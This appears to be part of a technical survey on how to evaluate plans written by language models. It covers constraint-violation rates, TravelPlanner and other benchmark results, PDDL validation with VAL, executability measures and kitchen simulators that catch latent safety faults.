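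| Model | Answered runs | With a violation | Correct | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 123 | 27 (22%) | 88 | 8 |
| Nova Pro | 122 | 28 (23%) | 30 | 64 |

GPT-6 Astra did the task correctly nearly three times as often as Nova Pro, but the two models look about equally good if only violations are counted. More than half of Nova Pro's answers broke no rule but still didn't do the task.

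Sadon and colleagues also discouraged excessive caution by giving some tasks a "safe twin", which looks the same except that the requested action is proper. Refusing a safe twin counts as a violation. Planning tests can do this too, for instance by using the same request twice, once from someone with a nut allergy and once from someone who wants nuts.

Tasks that a model leaves unanswered need a separate count. Sadon's team left them out of the violation rate. They acknowledged that this favours a model that refuses to start a hard task, and listed the unanswered tasks beside the rate so that readers could correct for it. Only 33 of 2,337 runs went unanswered, so leaving them out made little difference in that study.

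Correctly refusing an impossible task is different from giving no answer. *Trip+* (2026), another test of travel planning, first checks whether the model chose the right kind of response: a plan, a question to the user or a statement that no solution exists. If the choice is wrong, the response fails and the tests of plan quality don't run.

Of TREK's 800 tasks, 267 are impossible, and the model has to say why. Qi and colleagues report results on these separately because they are much easier. GPT-5.6 gave the correct reason on 97.0% of the impossible tasks but wrote a plan that passed every test on only 46.2% of the solvable ones. A combined score of 63% would make its planning look better than it is.

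A violation rate should therefore appear next to the share of tasks on which the plan reached its goal and the number of tasks left unanswered. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a low rate comes from careful planning or from hardly any planning.

### TravelPlanner: individual tests and whole plans

TravelPlanner, the set of 1,225 trip requests, is a widely used example of this approach. The trips last three, five or seven days. In the full version, the model has to search a database of about four million records for flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and then write the plan. In an easier version, it receives the relevant information at the start.

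Xie and colleagues test two groups of constraints. Five "hard" constraints come from the traveller and cover budget, house rules such as "no pets", room type, cuisine and transport. Eight "commonsense" constraints apply without anyone stating them. For example, the plan must name only places in the database, include somewhere to sleep and meet each hotel's minimum stay.

The team acknowledged that common sense is partly a matter of taste. One of the eight constraints forbids eating at the same restaurant twice, which many travellers would be happy to do. A list of constraints can therefore include some that the user doesn't have, as well as miss some that the user does.

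For each group, the micro pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the plans satisfy, and the macro pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint in the group. For the four plans in the earlier example, these rates are 75% and 50%, which is 100% minus the corresponding violation rates. The final pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy both groups in full. A request that never gets a plan counts as a failure. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) adds that a plan automatically fails the hard constraints if it leaves out key information or invents an entry, so an empty plan does not pass.

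The table shows results from 2024 and 2026, in percent, on the 180 requests set aside for validation:

| System | Delivered | Commonsense micro / macro | Hard micro / macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 89.4 | 61.1 / 2.8 | 15.2 / 10.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, information supplied (2024) | 100 | 80.4 / 17.2 | 47.1 / 22.2 | 4.4 |
| Greedy search for low cost (2024) | 100 | 74.4 / 0 | 60.8 / 37.8 | 0 |
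| ReAct with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | 95.0 | 78.6 / 16.1 | 83.8 / 61.7 | 7.2 |
| State-Centric Decision Process with GPT-4o (2026) | 100 | 95.6 / 65.6 | 97.4 / 93.9 | 65.6 |
| Behavior Forest (2026) | 100 | 98.4 / 94.4 | 90.0 / 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Behavior Forest, information supplied (2026) | 100 | 99.4 / 96.1 | 93.8 / 94.4 | 94.4 |

The 2024 results show why the two groups need separate figures. The greedy search, a simple program that picks cheap options, met all the hard constraints more often than GPT-4-Turbo. But none of its plans met all the commonsense constraints, so its final pass rate was zero.

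The gap between micro and macro rates is mostly what you would expect from the number of constraints. With the information supplied, GPT-4-Turbo satisfied 80.4% of individual commonsense constraints. If the eight constraints were independent and equally hard, 0.804⁸, or 17.5%, of its plans would satisfy all of them, which is close to the actual 17.2%. A planner that satisfies four in five constraints can therefore seem competent even though most of its plans break at least one.

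Results for each constraint show what needs fixing. On the easiest of the 1,000 test requests, with the information supplied, GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction, and 99.4% of its routes between cities were reasonable. Only 37.4% of its plans kept to the budget, and the same share respected minimum stays. Both constraints depend on the whole trip, so the model could not satisfy them by checking one booking at a time.

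Later systems did much better, largely by organising the work differently. ReAct, a standard method in which a model alternates between reasoning and looking things up, still reached a final pass rate of only 7.2% with a 2026 model. Jeong and colleagues had the model turn each requirement into a condition and confirm it before moving on. Together with a filter that removed options violating the budget or other constraints, this raised the rate to 65.6% with the older GPT-4o. In *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided each trip into transport, lodging, meals and attractions. Their system plans these in parallel, then checks whole-trip constraints such as the budget. They report final pass rates of 91.67% in the full version and 94.44% with the information supplied, well above the earlier methods in their comparison.

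However, the 91.67% doesn't fit the paper's results for each constraint. A third of the tasks are of medium difficulty, and each of these has exactly two hard constraints: the budget and one of house rule, room type or cuisine. On these tasks, the system satisfied 90% of the house rules, 83.33% of the room types and 81.82% of the cuisines. At most 90% of the medium plans can therefore have met both constraints, but the paper gives a final pass rate of 93.33% for them. The percentages imply that 51 of the 60 medium plans met their second constraint. If these results are right, the final pass rate over all 180 tasks can't be higher than 160/180, or 88.9%. Readers can find such errors only if a paper reports its results by kind of constraint.

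The ranking of systems can also depend on how missing plans are counted. Yuan and colleagues compared their system, Behavior Forest, with llm-rwplanning, which delivers a plan only if it satisfies every commonsense constraint. llm-rwplanning delivered 162 plans for the 180 tasks, and 153 of them passed every test. That is 85% of all tasks but 94.4% of the delivered plans. Behavior Forest delivered a plan for every task, so its pass rate is 91.67% either way. It therefore ranks higher only if missing plans count as failures. Counting them as failures suits someone who needs a plan for every trip, but leaving them out may be more useful if a person can take over whenever the system doesn't deliver a plan.

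Passing all 13 tests doesn't guarantee a good trip. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on planning routes through real road networks, doesn't use TravelPlanner and similar benchmarks because they take travel times from a table. A system could get a perfect score without working out a route.

No list can rule out gaps like this, but an evaluator can find many of them by reading a sample of plans that passed. When a plan has a fault that no test caught, the evaluator should add a test and run it on every system, because even small changes to the rules can change the results. After a first round of results, Sadon's team added rules to settle several unclear cases. The new rules made another 33 runs across nine models count as violations and raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%. Evaluators who publish a violation rate should therefore state which version of the list they used.

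### AdaPlanBench: rules kept, tasks not done

Household tasks rarely come with a database of prices and opening hours. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) generated constraints for 307 such tasks from the plans that models wrote for them. If a plan for smoothing a suit used an iron, a language model extracted the iron as a tool and turned it into a world constraint (there is no iron at home) and a user constraint (the person worries about tools that produce high heat). The models then had to plan around these constraints, and more constraints were generated from their new plans. At the middle of three difficulty levels, each task had about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints.

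Each of these constraints is hidden from the model until it proposes a plan that violates it. The model then tries again. The attempt ends when a plan violates nothing, when the model runs out of turns, or when it goes two turns in a row without violating a new constraint, which usually means it is repeating known mistakes.

Liu and colleagues report two rates. The valid plan rate is the share of tasks that end with a plan that violates no constraint. "Valid" has a looser meaning here than in the rest of this text, because the plan doesn't have to work. Accuracy is the share of tasks that end with a plan that violates no constraint and also scores at least 4 out of 5 for each of four qualities: whether its tools would be in the home, whether they could physically do what the plan asks, whether the plan would accomplish the task, and whether it is safe. Language models judged both the constraints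 and the four qualities, so their errors can affect both rates.

These are the results for five of the ten models at the middle level:

| Model | Valid plan rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.21% | 34.53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.23% | 43.32% |
| GPT-5 | 89.58% | 67.75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.71% | 29.32% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 67.75% | 42.35% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ten models at finding a plan that broke no rules, but it ranked sixth in accuracy. Only 38% of its rule-abiding plans also counted as accurate, compared with 76% for GPT-5. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest valid plan rate but the fourth-highest accuracy. Across all models, the weakest of the four qualities was usually whether the plan would accomplish the task. If the rules exclude an iron, a steamer and anything hot, a model can always suggest smoothing the suit by hand, which breaks no rule but may leave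 the wrinkles in.

Two follow-up experiments show that raising one rate may barely raise the other, or may even lower it. Reminding four models of every constraint revealed so far typically raised the valid plan rate by 5 to 15 percentage points, but raised accuracy by less than 3 points for three of the four. Telling models which of the four qualities a failed plan lacked, and letting them revise it, raised accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the valid plan rate by roughly 20 to 40 points. In fixing the reported weakness, the models often broke constraints they had previously met.

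User constraints were harder than world constraints when the researchers tested each kind alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because a single preference can rule out many tools. "There is no iron" removes one option, while "nothing that produces high heat" also removes the steamer and the hair dryer. Counting each as one constraint hides this difference, which is another reason to report the two kinds separately. Real preferences are often vaguer than these, so the results may understate how hard it is to satisfy people.

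### CCTU: violations during the work

Constraints can also apply to how a model works, not just to its finished plan. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, wrote 200 tasks in which a model answers questions by calling software functions. The tasks contain 12 kinds of constraint in four groups:

| Group | What the constraints limit |
|---|---|
| Resource | rounds of interaction, total calls, calls to particular functions |
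| Behaviour | the order of calls, which calls must happen together, how many can |
| Toolset | which functions exist, what information each needs and in what form |
| Response | the length, format and required content of the final answer |

Each task combines four to 12 kinds of constraint, with an average of seven. Every constraint has its own checking program. A language model wrote these programs, and computer science students reviewed and corrected them until two students in a row found no errors. The programs run after every step and report any mistakes to the model doing the task, so it can try to correct them.

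All nine models violated at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.83%. Violations were most common in the resource and response groups. Models often exceeded the limit on calls, possibly because their training rewards reaching an answer by trial and error, however many attempts it takes. In their final answers, they tended to summarise their findings and leave out details the task required.

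Ye and colleagues also report two scores that treat corrected violations differently. The solve rate ignores violations that the model later corrects, while the perfect solve rate counts only tasks solved without any violation. With extended reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest solve rate, at 34.17%, but its perfect solve rate was only 14.83%. GPT-5.2 solved fewer tasks, 24.50%, but had the highest perfect solve rate, 18.17%. More than half of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved involved a violation, compared with about a quarter for GPT-5.2.

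Which rate to use depends on whether mistakes can be reversed. If a model is drafting an itinerary, someone can fix a wrong date before booking, so the solve rate is a fair measure. If a robot is carrying out a laboratory protocol, adding the wrong chemical may ruin the sample, and correcting the next step won't help, so the perfect solve rate is more relevant.

CCTU acknowledges that its 12 kinds of constraint don't cover all those found in real use. A list for a household robot, for instance, would also need limits on where the robot may go and what it may touch.

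### Weighting violations by severity

All the rates so far treat violations alike. A soup that contains cream for a guest with a milk allergy counts the same as a soup that is five minutes late. One remedy is to give each constraint a weight and calculate a weighted rate for each plan:

weighted rate = total weight of violated constraints / total weight of all constraints that apply

Suppose the soup task has three constraints: no milk (weight 10), the budget (weight 2) and serving by one o'clock (weight 1). Plan X adds cream, while plan Y goes sixty cents over budget and is five minutes late. Without weights, Y looks worse because it violates two of the three constraints and X violates only one. With weights, X has a violation score of 10/13 (77%) and Y has 3/13 (23%), which is much closer to how the guests would judge the plans.

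Choosing the weights is difficult. If the evaluator had given milk a weight of 2 instead of 10, X would score 40% and Y 60%, and Y would look worse again. Anyone who sets the weights after seeing the plans can often choose the winner, so they should be fixed in advance, ideally by people who would bear the consequences. Averaging weighted rates over many plans can also hide a serious violation, because a hundred punctual plans can offset one with a dangerous meal.

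Weights also don't measure how badly a plan breaks a constraint. TREK's budget test does, using a score of e^(−4x) for a plan that exceeds its budget by a share x. A plan 25% over budget scores 0.37, and one 50% over scores 0.14. These partial scores help show where a planner falls short, but they don't make the plan acceptable. TREK's main success rate counts only plans with a full score on every test.

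For the most serious faults, a pass or fail is safer than a weight. A TREK plan fails outright if it books nothing, invents a flight or hotel, leaves out something the traveller explicitly required, or schedules most visits outside opening hours. A meal that contains an allergen should also fail outright. An evaluator can then report the number of these failures alongside the number and size of the other faults, for example "2 of 100 meals contained an allergen, and 15 went over budget, by a median of 4%". Readers can use these figures to decide whether the planner is safe to use, without accepting someone else's weights.

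## Checking whether a plan can be executed

A list of constraints catches only the faults that someone thought to list. Whether a step can happen also depends on the earlier steps. For example, nobody can pour from an empty saucepan, and the earlier steps determine whether the saucepan is empty. An evaluator can find such faults by simulating the plan in a program that tracks the situation after every step.

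### The check as an algorithm

The program needs a description of the starting situation, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every possible action. The check then has five steps:

1. **Parse the plan.** Turn each step into an action with arguments, so that "fill the saucepan with water" becomes fill(saucepan).
2. **Set the current state** to the starting situation, as a list of facts such as "the stove is off".
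3. **Test the next action.** Compare its preconditions with the current state. If one of them is false, stop and report which action failed and why.
4. **Apply the action's effects.** Add the facts it makes true and delete those it makes false. Go back to step 3 until no actions remain.
5. **Test the goal** against the final state.

Five actions are enough to describe the tea task:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
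|---|---|---|
| fill(vessel) | the vessel is usable | the vessel contains cold water |
| place(vessel, stove) | the vessel is usable | the vessel is on the stove |
| switch_on(stove) | the stove is off | the stove is on |
| boil(vessel) | the vessel contains water and is on the stove, and the stove is on | the water is boiling |
| pour(vessel, cup) | the vessel contains water | the water is in the cup and the vessel is empty |

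At the start, the stove is off, the saucepan and cup are usable, and the kettle is not. The goal is to have boiling water in the cup.

Plan A begins with fill(kettle), which requires a usable vessel. The kettle is not usable, so the check stops there, with 0 of 5 actions executable. The count depends partly on how the description defines fill. If fill did not require a usable vessel, the plan would fail at step 2 instead, with 1 of 5 actions executable.

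Plan B, which uses the saucepan, passes:

| Words in the plan | Action | Preconditions hold? | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| pour water into the saucepan | fill(saucepan) | yes | the saucepan contains cold water |
| heat it on the stove | place(saucepan, stove) | yes | the saucepan is on the stove |
| | switch_on(stove) | yes | the stove is on |
| until it boils | boil(saucepan) | yes | the water is boiling |
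| then fill the cup | pour(saucepan, cup) | yes | boiling water is in the cup |

### How parsing errors enter

Plan B passes only if the parser reads "heat it on the stove" as two actions, placing the saucepan on the stove and switching the stove on. If the parser finds only the first, the stove stays off and boil(saucepan) fails. The check then rejects a sound plan after 2 of 4 actions.

"Fill the cup" can also be misread as fill(cup), which is closer to the wording than the correct reading, pour(saucepan, cup). Every action then executes, but the cup ends up full of cold tap water, so the plan fails the goal test.

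A parser that fills in missing steps can cause the opposite error, letting a faulty plan pass. The reference plan without "turn on the stove" should fail, but a language model that parses it may add the missing action, because people who put a pan on a stove normally turn the stove on.

How much the parser may fill in depends on who or what will carry out the plan, since a robot may need every command spelled out. An evaluator should set the parser's rules before seeing any plans and, as with extracted resources, check a sample by hand, including some plans that passed.

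### PDDL and VAL

Planning researchers usually write these descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A domain file defines the kinds of facts that can be true and the actions with their preconditions and effects. A problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL, the fill action looks like this, with a question mark before each variable:

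```
(:action fill
  :parameters (?v)
  :precondition (usable ?v)
  :effect (has-cold-water ?v))
```

VAL, the validator Pallagani and colleagues used for their puzzle plans, takes the two files and a plan. According to Huang and colleagues, VAL tests each action's preconditions and then compares the final state with the goal. It returns an error if either test fails.

In *Position*, a call for more rigorous testing, planning researchers Katz, Kokel and colleagues recommend an independent validator that is sound, meaning it never accepts an invalid plan. They warn that without one, evaluators can count faulty plans as solutions. But a validator checks a plan only against the files it is given. If the problem file wrongly lists the kettle as usable, VAL will accept plan A.

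### Executable plans, executable shares and valid plans

Researchers report three measures from this check:

- The **executability rate** is the share of plans in which every action can be carried out.
- The **executable share** of a single plan is the number of actions before the first failure, divided by the number of actions in the plan.
- The **success rate** is the share of plans that are valid.

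Here are five plans for the tea task, with their BLEU-4 scores for comparison:

| Plan | Executable share | Valid? | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, with the broken kettle | 0 of 5 | no | 0.80 |
| Reference, but pouring before the water boils | 4 of 5 | no | 0.87 |
| Reference without "turn on the stove" | 2 of 4 | no | 0.83 |
| "Fill the saucepan with water" and nothing else | 1 of 1 | no | 0.01 |
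| Plan B | 5 of 5 | yes | 0 |

Two of the five plans are fully executable, so the executability rate is 40%. The success rate is 20%, and the average executable share is 0.66.

The executable share depends on where the first fault lies, not on how serious it is. Plan A has a share of 0, even though replacing "kettle" with "saucepan" would repair it completely. The one-step plan has a perfect share, even though the host gets no tea. Short plans that achieve little do well on executability, and empty plans do well on violation rates, because they have few or no steps that could go wrong.

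### A study of 16,000 attempts

The October 2026 revision of *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* applied all three measures to eight models. Each model got 100 problems from each of five sets: Blocksworld with three blocks, Blocksworld with more blocks, Logistics, Elevator and Satellite. Each problem came in four prompts, which made 16,000 attempts in total. Three of the prompts were in English: one with no example, one with a single example, and one with chain-of-thought instructions to track the state after each action. The fourth was in PDDL with one example.

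Of the 16,000 attempts, 5,479 gave no usable plan, because the model produced nothing, ran out of time or wrote something the parser could not read. The researchers discarded these and evaluated the remaining 10,521. The paper's percentages imply that about 33% of the evaluated plans were valid, or about 22% of all attempts if the discarded ones count as failures.

Discarding attempts that produce no plan to evaluate can distort comparisons even more for individual models. Qwen3 14B had a success rate of 50% on the larger Blocksworld problems with PDDL prompts, but only 4% over all four kinds of prompt. Both figures can be right only if at most about 30 of its 100 PDDL attempts produced a plan to evaluate.

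Among the invalid plans, 58.3% failed at the first action. The paper takes this as a sign that the models don't keep track of the state, since the first action depends only on the starting situation, which the prompt describes. However, some of these failures look like parsing or formatting errors. On the larger Blocksworld problems, with English prompts and one example, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had a success rate of 0% and identical averages, to two decimal places, on every other reported measure. With PDDL or chain-of-thought prompts, they solved 90% to 100% of the problems.

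Three separately trained models are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way on a hundred problems that they can otherwise solve. It is more likely that they wrote similar, sensible plans that the parser misread, or used block names that did not match the problem files. The three models also had success rates of 0% to 2% with the other English prompts for Logistics and with English prompts without an example for Blocksworld. Together, these combinations could account for up to 1,500 of the roughly 4,100 plans that failed at the first action. The 58.3% figure therefore probably overstates how often the models planned badly from the start.

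### Equal success, different failures

The results for Satellite show how far executability and success can diverge. In this set, satellites have to turn towards targets, switch on and calibrate instruments, and take pictures:

| Prompt | Executable plans | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| English, no example | 51% | 3% |
| English, one example | 44% | 10% |
| English, chain of thought | 96% | 17% |
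| PDDL, one example | 65% | 57% |

Chain-of-thought prompts gave by far the highest share of executable plans, but PDDL prompts gave more than three times as many valid ones. One likely reason is that a satellite can almost always turn to another target, so a plan can be executable even if it leaves out some of the required pictures.

Three models tied on success in Satellite, but their other results differed:

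| Model | Valid plans | Executable plans | Average executable share | Average edits to reach the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 74% | 0.79 | 13.29 |
| GPT 6 Sol | 39% | 97% | 0.97 | 8.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 54% | 0.55 | 9.03 |

Such ties are the paper's main argument against relying on success rate alone. Success rate scores all invalid plans the same, whether they need one correction or a complete rewrite. It also does not show where a plan went wrong, which people need to know to improve a model. Katz and colleagues add that success rate does not measure the quality of the valid plans or the resources used to produce them. They recommend also reporting running time, memory, calls to the model and retries.

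This argument is strongest when someone will repair the failed plans. An engineer correcting them by hand might prefer GPT 6 Sol's plans, which needed the fewest edits. If a robot runs each plan without supervision, an invalid plan that needs 8 edits is no better than one that needs 13.

The tie seems to come from discarding attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 had success rates of 0%, 33%, 27% and 81% on the four kinds of prompt. With 100 attempts per kind, that is at most 141 valid plans out of 400, or 35%. The same calculation gives at most 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39% for GPT 6 Sol. If missing plans count as failures, GPT 6 Sol probably has the highest success rate too.

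### Partial credit for invalid plans

To separate better failures from worse ones, the paper proposes a score between 0 and 1 based on similarity. For an invalid plan, a program calculates the score like this:

1. It takes the closest of five short valid plans as the reference.
2. The program pairs the plan's actions with those of the reference. An identical action in the same position earns 1, an identical action elsewhere earns 0.5, and partly matching actions usually earn less.
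3. It adds two thirds of the length of the longest unbroken series of shared actions and one third of the length of the longest series with gaps.
4. It divides the total by twice the number of actions in the plan and reduces the result if the plan is too long or too short.
5. It then rotates the order of the actions and consistently renames objects to bring the plan closer to the reference, and scores this altered version too. The final score is the average of the two.

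Valid plans skip this procedure. Their score is the length of the shortest valid plan divided by their own length.

The paper's running example has three blocks. Block c is on block a, block b is on the table, and the goal is to put b on c. The shortest plan is to pick up b and stack it on c. Gemma 4 26B instead wrote four actions: pick up c, stack c on a, stack b on c, stack a on b. The first action is impossible because "pick up" works only for blocks on the table and c is on a, so the executable share is 0.

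The reference for this plan takes c off a, puts it back, picks up b and stacks it on c. The first two actions achieve nothing, but the second, "stack c on a", also appears in the generated plan. The paired actions contribute 1.87 and the shared series adds 1.33, so the similarity is (1.87 + 1.33) / (2 × 4), or 0.40. After rotating and renaming, it is 0.77. The generated plan's final score is 0.59, although its first action cannot be executed.

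By the same rules, the reference plan would score 2/4, or 0.50, because it is valid but uses four actions when two are enough. This is lower than the score of the plan compared against it.

Renaming objects makes it especially hard to detect when a plan uses an unavailable resource. If the domain file gives the kettle and the saucepan the same type, the program can rename the kettle to the saucepan, which turns plan A into a perfect plan. The altered version scores 1 and the original at least 0.45, so plan A's final score is at least 0.725. Plan B has the minimum five actions and scores 1. But if plan B also included rinsing the cup and wiping the counter, it would have seven actions and score 5/7, or 0.71, which is lower than the score of plan A, with its broken kettle.

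In the paper's favour, the score had an average correlation of 0.628 with the other measures, compared with 0.598 for success rate and 0.583 for executability rate. The difference is too large to be chance, but it is partly due to several of the other measures relying on the same comparison with the reference as the score does. These include the average quality of the paired actions and the number of edits needed.

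The score can still help in studying failures. Rotating and renaming repaired far more plans from the 2025 models than from the 2026 models. On the simplest problems in two of the sets, these changes raised the success rate by 27.6% for the older models and 11.1% for the newer ones. The paper suggests that the older models more often adapted a memorised plan without fitting it to the new problem.

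Invalid plans can outscore valid ones when both are scored on the same scale. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the success rate for all plans and a similarity score only for the invalid ones. Alternatively, the evaluator can run a planning program from the state where the generated plan stopped and count the actions still needed to reach the goal, which doesn't require comparing the plan with a reference.

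### Adding a constraint to a known problem

A validator can enforce a constraint only if it is in the files. For CoPE, the benchmark in which one-sentence constraints halved performance, Huang and colleagues wrote 100 constraints for Blocksworld and 100 for a game about finding a coin in a house, and edited the PDDL files to match. For "Do not stack block1 on top of block2", they made three additions:

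- a new kind of fact, `do-not-stack`, for a pair of blocks
- a new precondition for the stack action, `(not (do-not-stack ?ob ?underob))`
- a new fact in the initial state, `(do-not-stack block1 block2)`

Once the files include the rule, VAL rejects a plan that breaks it, just as it rejects one that includes a physically impossible action. With the old files, VAL would accept the same plan, so failing to update them is as serious as keeping an outdated reference plan.

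Other constraints take more work to express, such as the rule that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. One way is to add a fact recording that the red block has just moved, and to forbid every action except moving the yellow block while that fact is true. The goal must also require the fact to be false, or a plan could end right after moving the red block.

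The team tested two ways of planning. In one, the model writes the plan itself. In the other, it writes PDDL files and a conventional planning program searches for the plan. These are the success rates of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the study, without and with a constraint. In the second method, the model first wrote files for the unconstrained problem and then edited them:

| Blocksworld version | Model writes the plan | Model writes and edits PDDL |
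|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98% → 59% | 97% → 74% |
| 50 blocks | 97% → 42% | 71% → 43% |
| Nonsense names for blocks and actions | 88% → 25% | 100% → 55% |

A high success rate on a familiar problem is therefore weak evidence of success on the same problem with one extra rule. Performance may drop partly because the constrained problems need longer plans. Memory of well-known examples probably also contributes, since Blocksworld has been a standard test for decades and performance fell furthest when the names were also unfamiliar.

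Huang and colleagues checked every plan against their own files, even when the model had written PDDL. Checking against the model's files would have hidden its mistakes, because any constraint missing from those files would also have been missing from the test. A plan can still be valid by luck when the model's files are wrong. The team looked for such cases in 20 samples, found none and called the rate negligible, but with so few samples the true rate could be as high as 14%.

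Some of the constraints make a problem unsolvable. A validator can show that a particular plan fails, but it cannot confirm that no plan exists. For that, an evaluator needs either a separate proof or a planning program that can search all the possibilities.

### When a tool fails during the work

A check in advance assumes that every tool will work as described. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. Their 327 tasks come from retail, and a model has to search for suitable software functions among 1,665 and combine at least five of them to find an answer. In some runs, the researchers replaced functions that the model needed with faulty ones:

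- An **explicit failure** returns an error message, such as "endpoint unavailable".
- A **silent failure** returns a useless value without warning, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund.
- A **misleading function** does something related but different, such as looking up the status of an order instead of a refund.

Every task still had at least one working solution. GPT-5.4 answered 51.90% of the tasks correctly without the replacements, about 30% when only one route to the answer remained, and 11.36% when that route was the longest.

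Silent failures did the most damage in all four models tested this way. When a call returns an error message, the model can see that it failed and try something else. After a silent failure, models more often used the false value in a later call, which carried the error forward. The tea equivalent is a kettle whose light goes out, as if the water had boiled, while the water is still cold.

When a model was about to stop with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times, but most models improved by less than five percentage points. In failed runs, the model had often already found a function that would have helped but chose another. This was true of 71.1% of the unhelpful calls in runs with faulty functions and 78.0% in runs without them.

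These models planned as they went, so the results don't apply directly to plans written in full beforehand. Those plans are probably even more fragile, because they can't adapt to a failure unless they include an alternative. An evaluator can test for this by making a resource fail halfway through the simulation. If the task calls for a plan that copes with failures, the evaluator should give credit for steps such as "if the kettle stays cold, use the saucepan".

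### When damage shows only later

Plan B leaves the stove on, as does the reference plan. The check did not detect this fault because the goal covers only the water in the cup, so both plans count as valid under the description above.

*VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) gives each of 150 household tasks separate success goals and safety goals. For making toast, the success goal is a slice of bread on the plate, and the safety goal is that the toaster is off. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the planner and a stronger model as a critic, the system met all the success goals in 54% of the 100 VirtualHome tasks but all the safety goals in only 38%. On the other 50 tasks, the figures were 78% and 74%. A test with only success goals would not have shown the gap between success and safety. Newer models would probably do better.

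A check at the end of a plan can detect a stove or toaster left on. Contamination is harder to detect because it spreads during the plan. SIMMER, the kitchen simulator by Lu and colleagues, therefore checks plans in two phases. During execution, the program tests preconditions and records hidden changes, such as contamination spreading from food to a board and on to other food. After the last step, an audit flags appliances left on and contaminated food served without being cooked first.

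The program keeps checking after the first failure, so it can count several faults per plan, though one early mistake may cause several later ones. None of the six models wrote more than 17 faultless plans for the 100 recipes. Between 20% and 45% of plans contained a fault that no later step could undo.

Lu and colleagues also compared several ways of planning with GPT-5.4. Immediate failures are actions whose preconditions don't hold, while latent failures are those that let the plan continue:

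| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Faultless plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan at once | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Inner Monologue, with feedback after each step | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct, with feedback after each step | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Predicting the effects of each action first, without feedback | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

With feedback from the simulator, ReAct almost eliminated immediate failures, but latent failures rose by more than three quarters. The feedback did not include hidden damage, and the extra actions the model took to recover from errors created more chances to cause it. ReAct produced the fewest faultless plans, though it would look like the best method if plans were judged on executability alone. It also cost about 25 times as much to run as the method that predicts effects.

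A follow-up experiment tested two parts of that method separately. Asking the model only to track the state cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures, such as using a dirty chopping board, at 1.13. Asking it only to look for hazards halved latent failures to 0.55 but barely changed immediate ones.

### What simulators leave out, and what they cost

Every simulator omits something. Lu and colleagues note that earlier household simulators mostly track where objects are and simple conditions such as open or closed. Those simulators cannot detect contamination. SIMMER can, but it only covers kitchens, and it would need more facts about each guest and ingredient to check whether a plan avoids allergens.

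Simulators can also be too strict. The most common immediate failures in SIMMER came from ignoring the robot's physical limits, for example by picking up an egg while already holding a bowl. If people will carry out the plans, this should not count as a failure. Otherwise a method's plans can become more executable without becoming much more useful, as happened with PlaSma in VirtualHome.

Building a detailed simulator takes a lot of work. For SIMMER, the team collected recipes from two websites and used GPT-5.4 to extract the actions and objects. People then corrected the extractions, merged duplicates such as "place on" and "put on", and reviewed every rare item. They wrote full descriptions for two recipes as examples, had GPT-5.4 draft the rest, and corrected those drafts by hand. The resulting simulator covers only kitchens. This effort is easier to justify for a laboratory that will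 check thousands of protocols with the same equipment than for someone planning one meal.

An evaluator should also test the simulator before relying on it. Plans that people have carried out successfully should pass, and copies of them with a known fault should fail. If one of the successful plans fails, the parser or the description probably contains an error. If a plan with the broken kettle passes, a precondition or a fact is missing.

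## Judging free-text plans when no checker exists

An evaluator who has only a plan's text and no simulator can translate the plan into formal actions that a program can check, or ask people or a language model to judge it.

Translation suits fields where the same operations recur, such as laboratory work, because the definitions of the actions can be reused for many plans. Human judges suit small sets of plans, and constraints that are dangerous to break or take expert knowledge to check. A model judge suits large sets of plans whose constraints are clear but can be checked only by reading the text, provided people check a sample of its verdicts.

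### BioPlanner: protocols as function calls

A laboratory protocol is a set of written instructions for an experiment. O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues (2023), in *BioPlanner*, took 100 biology protocols from a public website and used them to test language models in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a protocol and defines the functions it needs, about ten on average, such as add_salt(solution, salt, volume_ratio).
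2. GPT-4 rewrites the protocol as calls to these functions. A program returns an error message if the code is not valid Python, if a function has no arguments or if a number has no unit.
3. A scientist compares the result with the original and corrects it. Of the 100 translations, 59 needed no correction and 17 needed changes to more than three lines.
4. The model being tested gets the title, a short description and the list of functions, and has to write the protocol as function calls.

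A program can then detect any call to a function that is not on the list. It also compares the functions and the names of their arguments with those in the reference. To compare order, it counts the fewest calls that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other (the edit distance), and divides that count by the number of calls in the reference.

These separate scores show where two models differ. When the functions were listed in their original order, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored about 90% or more on precision and recall for functions. But the average edit distance was 0.50 for GPT-3.5 and 0.40 for GPT-4, so GPT-4 was better mainly at putting the steps in order.

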